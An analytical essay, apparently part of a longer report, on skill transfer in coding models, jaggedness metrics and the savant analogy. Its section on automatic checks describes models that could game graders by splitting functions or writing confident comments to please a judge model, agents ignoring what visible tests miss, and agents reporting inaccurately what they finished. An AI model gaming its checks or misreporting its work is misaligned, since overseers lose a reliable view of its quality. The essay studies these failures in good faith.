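Two tasks on the same subject may require different kinds of reasoning, which can limit how well skill transfers between them. *Mathematical Transfer in LLMs Follows Reasoning Approach More Than Topic* (2026) compared training on problems from the same branch of mathematics as the target problem with training on problems that required the same kind of reasoning. Training on the same kind of reasoning helped more in all 40 comparisons across models and target problems, even though the problems from the same branch were closer in wording to the target. Hu et al. (2026) likewise found in *Breaking Barriers* that gains from reinforcement learning can vanish in fields that need different patterns of reasoning.

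The Django results fit this account. Repairing a function in one answer covers the same subject as SWE-bench but doesn't use its method of searching, editing and testing over many steps. Writing a function in a harness is a different task that does use this method, and the trained models did far better at it than the original models.

For a maintainer, this means that practice at fixing Django bugs may help more with fixing similar bugs in another project than with reviewing Django code. Review requires other skills, such as noticing that a working patch also changes a file it shouldn't.

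### Models trained on many kinds of work

The models in these experiments were much smaller than those the leading companies train, and had extra training on a far narrower mix of tasks. Fu, Huang and colleagues also note a recent shift towards training models on their own attempts, so results about imitation may apply less to current models.

Shibaev and colleagues ran eight commercial models from 2025 on the Django tasks and found that improvements often extended across tasks. GPT-5 outscored GPT-4.1 by 8 points on generation, 13 on completion and 18 on repair. Google's models improved less evenly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 27 points higher than Gemini 2.5 Pro on completion but 7 points lower on repair.

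Improvement across many tasks doesn't prove transfer, because a company may have trained its model on every one of them. Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that progress now works this way, with models becoming good at what they practise. Reed points to companies that sell training tasks, one of which describes an engineer spending a week on a task that corrects a single observed weakness. Reed also argues that if reinforcement learning transferred widely, AI companies would have shown convincing evidence of it by now.

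That argument relies on companies publishing such evidence, but they publish little about their training. The smaller experiments also show some transfer, which is hard to reconcile with the strongest form of Reed's view. Outsiders could settle the matter only if a developer left one kind of work out of a leading model's training and then tested the model on it.

Whether a model learned each skill separately matters to users whose work is unusual or requires something the training never rewarded, but not to users whose work is among the tasks the model practised.

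### What automatic checks reward

Training may fail to reward readable code. In the discussion *How bad data teaches models to write terrible code*, staff at Mechanize, a company that makes training tasks, say each task has a prompt, an environment to work in, and a grader that scores the result. They add that about a year earlier, builders of such tasks could often take the code and tests from public repositories, much as SWE-bench does.

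During training on such a task, the model typically makes several attempts. The grader runs the tests on each attempt and gives it a reward, for example 1 if all the tests pass and 0 otherwise. A common method then adjusts the model to make attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely.

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the kernS bug. The table shows how far each reward is from the average, first when only the tests count and then when the grader deducts 0.4 for needless duplication.

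| Attempt | Tests | Difference from average, tests only | Difference from average, with deduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the original function | Pass | +0.5 | +0.6 |
| Copies the function and repairs the copy | Pass | +0.5 | +0.2 |
| Clear code that misses a case | Fail | −0.5 | −0.4 |
| Confused code that misses a case | Fail | −0.5 | −0.4 |

When tests alone determine the reward, training encourages a copied function exactly as much as a proper repair if both pass. It also discourages a clear but incorrect attempt as much as a confused one. The reward therefore neither favours bad code nor corrects it. The model will still learn to write clear code if such code happens to pass more often.

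The problem gets worse as the model improves. Once all four attempts pass, every reward equals the average and the model learns nothing more from the task, even if half of the attempts copied the function. With the deduction, two proper repairs would earn 1 each and two copies 0.6 each. The average would be 0.8, so training would favour the repairs and discourage the copies.

Companies use automatic graders because training produces more answers than any team of reviewers could read. Cheng and colleagues' fairly small experiment produced about 1.6 million answers over 200 rounds of training, each with 512 problems and 16 answers per problem.

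Tests can also fail to reward good working habits. Mechanize gave models 24 hours to write a program that imitates the Game Boy Advance, a handheld games console. The models could compare their work with a perfect reference version, but most checked only that a game would start. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 sometimes got past the start menu, but no model played the games. The programs usually started games well and then went wrong during play. Mechanize sells training tasks, so it has an interest in showing that existing ones fall short, but agents elsewhere also neglected whatever their visible tests didn't cover.

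### Rewarding quality directly

A grader can reward quality as well as test results. Mechanize points out that benchmarks and training tasks have the same three parts, so a company could in principle train a model on criteria like FrontierCode's.

Cost is one obstacle. Training needs far more tasks than a benchmark does, so, according to Mechanize, AI companies tend to buy cheaper tasks for training. At FrontierCode's 40 hours or more per task, 10,000 tasks would take at least 400,000 hours, or roughly 200 people working for a year.

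Cheaper graders are easier to exploit. For example, a model rewarded for low erosion could learn to split functions just to get them below the complexity limit. A language model could judge readability instead, but the model in training might learn to write whatever the judge scores highly, such as confident comments.

A third possibility is to reward code for how well it supports later changes. An agent would attempt a second change on top of the first, and the first would receive its full reward only if the second succeeded. Tests could do all the grading, so no one would have to judge style. This method would still miss problems that slow down a human reader but not an agent, and each attempt would require at least twice as much work.

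None of the experiments on Django or mathematics rewarded code quality, so they can't show how well rewarding it would work. Recent models write better code by the standards of Senior SWE-Bench, where Claude Opus 5.5's passing runs fell short on quality much less often than Claude Opus 4.7's. Training on quality could have caused that improvement, but so could greater general ability, and the scores alone aren't enough to tell which.

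## The comparison with an idiot savant

The small models that improved greatly at SWE-bench repairs but not at other Django work fit the old stereotype of the savant, a person with one exceptional talent and little other ability. Several well-known researchers have compared language models to savants. The comparison implies that a high score in one area is no evidence of ability elsewhere, which would matter to anyone choosing a coding agent. However, research only partly supports the stereotype.

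### Where the phrase comes from

*The idiot savant story* (Dawson, 2012) found uses of "idiot savant" from before 1887, when many accounts say the English doctor John Langdon Down coined it. The French physician Édouard Seguin used the phrase in an 1870 paper, which describes "the useless protrusion of a single faculty, accompanied by a woful general impotence". Five years later, George Grabham quoted Seguin in the British Medical Journal and disputed the claim that such people came almost entirely from wealthy families. Down himself wrote only that the term "has been given" to these children.

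Down described a boy of about twelve who could multiply two three-digit numbers as fast as Down could write them, but who couldn't give Down's name after two and a half years of almost daily conversation. Another boy read Gibbon's history of the Roman Empire and could then recite it. While reading the third page, he had skipped a line, noticed, and gone back. Whenever he recited that page afterwards, he skipped the same line and corrected himself again. Down called this "verbal adhesion", meaning that the boy remembered the words without understanding them.

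"Idiot" was a medical term in 1887, and "savant" comes from the French for "to know". Treffert (2013), a psychiatrist, explains in *Savant Syndrome* that "idiot" meant a person with an IQ below 25, though that definition must be later, since IQ tests did not exist in 1887. By the 1980s the phrase was an insult. Treffert proposed "savant syndrome" in 1988, though his review that year was still titled *The idiot savant*.

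The newer term has critics too. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, point out that savant syndrome isn't in the American manual of psychiatric diagnoses and that many autistic people find the concept deeply problematic. Most autistic people have no savant skill, and a talented autistic person may have no intellectual deficit.

### What research finds about savants

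According to Treffert, savant skills usually fall into five areas: music, art, calendar calculation (naming the weekday for any date), mathematics, and mechanical or spatial skill. The skill comes with a very deep but narrow memory. Most savants have a measured IQ between 50 and 70, but some reach 125 or more, so low general intelligence is common but not necessary.

General intelligence also explains little about who develops a gift. *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism* (Hughes, Ward and colleagues, 2018) cites earlier research in which savants had about the same standard intelligence as other autistic people. The study compared 44 autistic adults who had savant skills with 36 who did not and 31 adults with neither autism nor such skills. The savants reported greater sensitivity to sights and sounds, more obsessional behaviour, and a stronger drive to look for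 rules and patterns. Obsession could lead someone to practise for thousands of hours, and an eye for patterns could make that practice more effective. But the participants judged their own talents and traits, and they were able to volunteer for a study independently, so they may differ a good deal from the children Down described.

*Explaining and inducing savant skills* describes savants' recall of meaningless detail as "memory without understanding". The phrase fits the boy who recited Gibbon, but it fits calendar calculation less well, because many savants seem to have learned the calendar's rules. For example, the first of March fell on a Friday in 2013, a Saturday in 2014 and a Sunday in 2015, because an ordinary year is one day longer than 52 weeks. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language* reports that calendar savants can also work backwards to list the years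 in which March begins on a Friday, just as quickly as they name a weekday. Someone who had only memorised dates one by one would struggle to do that.

The rules can still be confined to one subject. *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* describes an adolescent who was much better at calendar calculation than at ordinary arithmetic. Calendar calculation doesn't depend on a disability, though. *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator* notes that the mathematicians A. C. Aitken and John Conway could do it too.

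Treffert once thought savants were "not very" creative, but he changed his mind after watching musicians progress over the years from copying to improvising and then composing. In a 1987 study that Treffert describes, five musical savants with an average IQ of 59 did better on tests of musical inventiveness than six children with two years of musical training. The sample is tiny, but the result is hard to reconcile with Seguin's phrase "useless protrusion".

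### Who has applied the idea to AI

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, discussed "idiot savant" AI in a 2023 CBS television interview (Pepping, 2023, *Geoffrey Hinton, "Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Talks Impact and Potential of AI*). Two years later, in *Software Is Changing (Again)*, a talk to students and young founders, Andrej Karpathy compared language models to the savant in the film *Rain Man*, who memorises telephone books. According to Circleback's summary, *Andrej Karpathy Keynote at YC AI Startup School*, his point was that language models know far more than any individual but make basic mistakes that people wouldn't.

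Karpathy's own term for this is "jagged intelligence". The example in the definition that Latent Space reproduces is a model that can solve complex mathematical problems but gives the wrong answer when asked whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger.

The philosopher Susan Schneider prefers the term "savant systems". Chilson and Schwitzgebel explain that such systems exceed human ability in at least one respect and fall short of it in others. Schneider counts chatbots as savant systems but stresses that they are far more general than a chess program.

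These comparisons contain up to three separate claims:

1. Models are exceptionally good at some narrow kinds of task.
2. Their general ability is weak.
3. The exceptional skill doesn't come from general ability, so it isn't evidence of any.

Karpathy and Schneider mostly argue for the first claim and a mild form of the second. The third matters most for coding agents because, if true, it would make a benchmark score nearly useless for predicting how well an agent does the rest of the job.

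### Sutskever's two students

The best-known argument for the third claim comes from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs SSI, and it doesn't mention savants. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, he described two students who take up competitive programming, in which contestants solve short puzzles against the clock. One practises for 10,000 hours, works through every available problem, memorises the techniques and becomes one of the best. The other practises for perhaps 100 hours and also does very well. Patel agreed that the second would probably have the better career.

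Sutskever said models are like the first student, only more so. Companies collect every contest problem they can find, generate variations, and train on them all, so a model's success in a contest is little evidence of how it will handle anything else. The second student's result is more informative because, with so little practice, the student must have relied on something more general, which Sutskever called the "it" factor. The contrast between the students is close to Chollet's distinction between having a skill and being able to acquire one quickly.

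Sutskever illustrated the weakness with a conversation in which the user points out a bug, and the model apologises and fixes it but introduces a second one. When told about the second bug, the model apologises again and brings the first one back. Sutskever offered two explanations. The first is that reinforcement learning may make models too single-minded. The second is that the people who design the training may take their ideas from the benchmarks on which they want the model to look good, and the models generalise too poorly for that training to help with other work. Patel remarked that in this case the researchers would be the ones doing the reward hacking.

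The analogy illustrates a view but is not evidence for it. It also leaves out the vast range of text a model trains on before any contest practice. Patel suggested that this training might amount to 10,000 hours of free practice in everything. Sutskever answered that this stage has no human counterpart.

The first student is not a savant either, since someone who has spent years on contests may otherwise be an ordinary engineer. Sutskever's argument therefore supports the third claim but not the second. A model could resemble the first student even if its general ability were quite good.

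### Measuring jaggedness

Deciding between these pictures requires some way to measure unevenness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, a paper from Google DeepMind, propose comparing models with people. On each task, they calculate how far the model is from the human average:

z = (model's score − average human score) ÷ standard deviation of human scores

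The standard deviation measures how widely people's scores vary. A z of 0 means the model equals the human average, and a z of 2 puts it above roughly 98% of people. Morris and colleagues suggest limiting z to between −3 and 3, so that one superhuman skill doesn't dominate the result. The jaggedness index, J, is the standard deviation of the model's z-scores. It is 0 if the model has the same z-score for every skill.

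Their worked example uses two tests and two Gemini models. The mathematics test is the 2025 AIME, which has 15 problems, and the visual test is the first version of Chollet's ARC puzzles.

| | Human average | Standard deviation | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics score | 6.24 | 3.5 | 13.20 | 14.25 |
| Visual puzzle score | 64.2% | 22.8% | 41% | 75% |
| Mathematics z | | | 1.99 | 2.29 |
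| Visual puzzle z | | | −1.02 | 0.47 |
| Average z | | | 0.49 | 1.38 |
| Jaggedness index J | | | 1.50 | 0.91 |

For Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics, z is (13.20 − 6.24) ÷ 3.5, or 1.99. With two tasks, J is half the distance between the two z-scores, or about 1.5. The newer model improved on both tests but gained more on the puzzles, which made it less jagged.

The choice of human baseline affects the result. The people who take the AIME have already done well in an earlier contest, while the puzzle scores come from a less select group. Against ordinary adults, both models would almost certainly reach the cap of 3 in mathematics, and J would be about 2.0 for the older model and 1.3 for the newer one. The cap can also hide unevenness, because a model that reached it on every task would have a J of 0 even if it were slightly above the cap on some tasks and far above it on others. Morris and colleagues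 present the figures as an illustration of the method and leave proper measurement to later research.

J alone can't identify a savant profile. Suppose two models are tested on five tasks. The first has a z-score of 3 on one task and −1.5 on the other four, which roughly fits the stereotype. The second has −3 on one task and 1.5 on the other four, so it is generally capable but has one severe weakness. Both have a J of 1.8, but their average z-scores are −0.6 and 0.6. A useful report would therefore give the average and the individual scores along with J.

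### Tasks that a program can check

Karpathy attributes the models' pattern of strengths to what a program can check. Traditional software could automate tasks that people could specify step by step, while training a neural network can automate tasks whose results they can verify, because the model can practise and find out how it did. For this to work, Karpathy says, the model must be able to restart from the same point, make many attempts efficiently, and receive an automatic reward.

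Repairing the kernS bug meets all three conditions, because a training system can restore the old version of SymPy in moments, let the model retry the repair hundreds of times, and run the tests after each attempt. None of the conditions holds for keeping SymPy easy to maintain. The consequences of a bad design may take a year to appear, nobody can rerun that year hundreds of times, and no simple program can measure how much easier the work would have been with a better design.

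Jason Wei, an AI researcher, makes the same prediction in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier’s law*. He expects AI abilities to have a jagged edge because it is much easier to train models on tasks with checkable answers. On his account, a task's difficulty for people matters less than whether a program can check the answer, so models could learn to prove hard theorems before they learn to review code sensibly.

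Karpathy's remarks about agents' code fit this explanation. In *Karpathy's Software 3.0 Playbook*, Karpathy says the code works but is "very bloaty, and there's a lot of copy-paste". The Playbook adds that nothing fundamental prevents AI companies from training for taste and that they haven't done so yet. If that is right, companies could fix the weakness through training.

Checkability can't be the whole explanation, because agents complete very few of the assignments in SWE-CoWork, which are also graded by automatic tests. Karpathy's second condition may account for this, since a run can take eight hours and produces only one reward.

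### How high the peaks are, and how low the valleys

The first of the three claims is easy to support. According to the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, a fairly short path of edges connects any two corners of a many-sided shape, even in a very high dimension. In November 2026 OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof, which was verified with the proof-checking program Lean. Huiberts (2026), in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, calls the problem one of the two big open ones in optimisation. No mathematician had settled it, so the comparison with a boy who multiplies quickly understates the achievement.

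"Narrow" fits less well. Savants typically have a single skill, whereas the leading models are strong in several areas, including mathematics, the sciences, factual knowledge and small software repairs.

The second claim, that general ability is weak, is wrong if it means that models do badly at most things. Down's patient couldn't learn the name of a man he met almost daily, whereas a leading model can explain a contract, translate a letter and find a bug in a program within the same conversation. Some weaknesses have also shrunk quickly. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse on the visual puzzles than about 85% of people, but its successor did better than the average person.

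A narrower version of the claim holds up better. Agents remain weak at long assignments where they must find out what people want, keep track of many requirements and report accurately on what they have finished. Because so much paid work has these features, an agent can be capable across a very wide range of subjects and still fail at most jobs without supervision. This is closer to the blind-spot profile above than to the savant profile, although the blind spot is large.

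Chilson and Schwitzgebel would object even to asking how good a model is overall. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals, and argue that there are far too many goals and environments to combine into one score without arbitrary choices. Two equally reasonable scoring schemes might rate the same system very differently. They call AI "strange intelligence" and warn against inferring too much from success or failure on a single test. An absurd mistake doesn't prove that a system lacks general intelligence, just as falling for optical illusions doesn't prove that people lack it.

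### When scores rise together

Desai and colleagues found that, across models, skill at one kind of task is usually a good predictor of skill at others, contrary to what the third claim implies. Epoch AI also combines many benchmarks into a single index of capability, which is informative only because the scores tend to rise and fall together. This pattern suggests a general factor, a single underlying quantity that accounts for much of the difference between models, as g does for people.

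Standard intelligence doesn't distinguish autistic people who have a savant skill from those who don't. But the AI model with the best repair score is usually among the best at other things too, which weakens the comparison with savants. This pattern also weakens part of Chilson and Schwitzgebel's case, since they say a single scale loses a great deal of information to the extent that abilities are only weakly correlated.

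A correlation depends on the ranking and spacing of scores, not on how high the scores are. In this invented example, four models attempt small repairs and whole assignments.

| | Small repairs | Whole assignments |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 40% | 4% |
| Model B | 55% | 7% |
| Model C | 70% | 10% |
| Model D | 85% | 13% |
| Competent engineer | 60% | 60% |

Each gain of 15 points on repairs comes with a gain of 3 points on assignments, so the two scores are perfectly correlated across the models. Yet model D beats the engineer by 25 points on repairs and trails by 47 on assignments. If the pattern continued, a model that solved every repair would complete only 16% of the assignments.

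Real scores can show a similar pattern. Among the six models that Snorkel AI and Cognition both tested, the share of runs that pass Senior SWE-Bench's tests correlates at about 0.94 with the share that also meet its quality standard, where 1 would be perfect. Yet every model's score drops by 20 to 29 percentage points when quality is also required. Some of that correlation is automatic, because a run has to pass the tests to count toward either share. But the tests-only rate also correlates at about 0.92 with scores on FrontierCode 2.0, a separate benchmark. Six models are too few for a precise estimate, and all these scores concern programming, so they provide no evidence about a factor that extends beyond it.

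A strong correlation also doesn't show that one ability produces another. Schoolchildren with bigger feet tend to know more words because they tend to be older. Similarly, a company with more computing power, more data and better methods can improve its models at many tasks at once, even if practice at one task doesn't help with the rest. Only controlled training experiments can show whether training a model on one task improves it at others, and in the small models trained this way, it often didn't.

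The third claim therefore describes narrowly trained models better than leading ones. It may also be wrong about savants. In Treffert's experience, encouraging a savant's talent usually improves language, social and everyday skills too, with no loss of the talent. This is a clinician's impression and not the result of a controlled trial, but if it is correct, practice transfers more widely in savants than in the models trained for SWE-bench.

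### Other explanations for the unevenness

Individual people are uneven too, more so than the averages that Morris and colleagues use as a baseline. A brilliant programmer may write terrible documentation. If people's scores on two tests have a correlation of 0.3 and follow the usual bell curve, about one person in 90 would have a gap between the two as large as Gemini 2.5 Pro's, and about one in eight would have a gap as large as Gemini 3 Pro's. With two tests and mismatched baselines, this is only a rough guide, but it shows that a model can be jagged without being more so than many people. To find out whether agents are more uneven than engineers, researchers would need to give individuals of both kinds the same wide set of software tasks and calculate J for each. If the engineers' values are similar, the agents' unevenness is not peculiar, though their weaknesses may be less convenient,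 because employers are used to human weaknesses and arrange teams around them.

A second possibility is that models lack context. Patel's essay *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* describes a biologist who spends part of the day deciding whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a kind of immune cell. An AI researcher replied that training a model to do this would be easy. Patel answers that nobody could build a training program for every such task, because every laboratory prepares its slides differently and every job contains hundreds of small tasks that people pick up as they go.

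This explanation has two versions, which call for different remedies. If the agent only lacks facts, supplying them should be enough. SWE-CoWork's test with full requirements is evidence against this as a complete explanation, since the two models that received them completed no more assignments. If the agent can't learn from experience on the job, it will need more than a better briefing. One could test this by leaving an agent on a project for several months with its notes and past review comments, then comparing it with a fresh copy of the same model. If the agent steadily improved towards the level of an experienced colleague, that would suggest context had been the main thing missing. If it did no better than the fresh copy, Patel's worry would be justified.

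Chollet favours a third explanation, that models depend on a vast store of knowledge and cope badly with anything unlike it. The boy who repeated his own slip in Gibbon is a human example. If this explanation is right, scores should fall as projects become less like public code, even when people find the work no harder. Models did score lower on the disguised versions of SWE-bench projects, but they kept most of their scores, so stored knowledge explains only part of their success. The Hirsch disproof is hard to explain as retrieval because there was no answer to retrieve. A defender could reply that the model combined known techniques in a new way, but much human mathematics does the same.

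Lastly, models may behave as they do because companies train them to be assistants. An assistant agrees readily and tries to finish what it was asked to do, whereas a good engineer sometimes says that the request is a mistake, asks questions before writing anything, or reports that the work is half done. The model in Sutskever's story acted like an assistant when it cheerfully restored the first bug. If this habit is the problem, instructions or a little training in an engineer's habits should help quickly, without teaching the model anything new about programming. The evidence so far is mixed. On SlopCodeBench, giving GPT-5.5 a list of bad habits to avoid made its code much tidier, so it could apparently write such code all along. But the code still got worse as the program grew.
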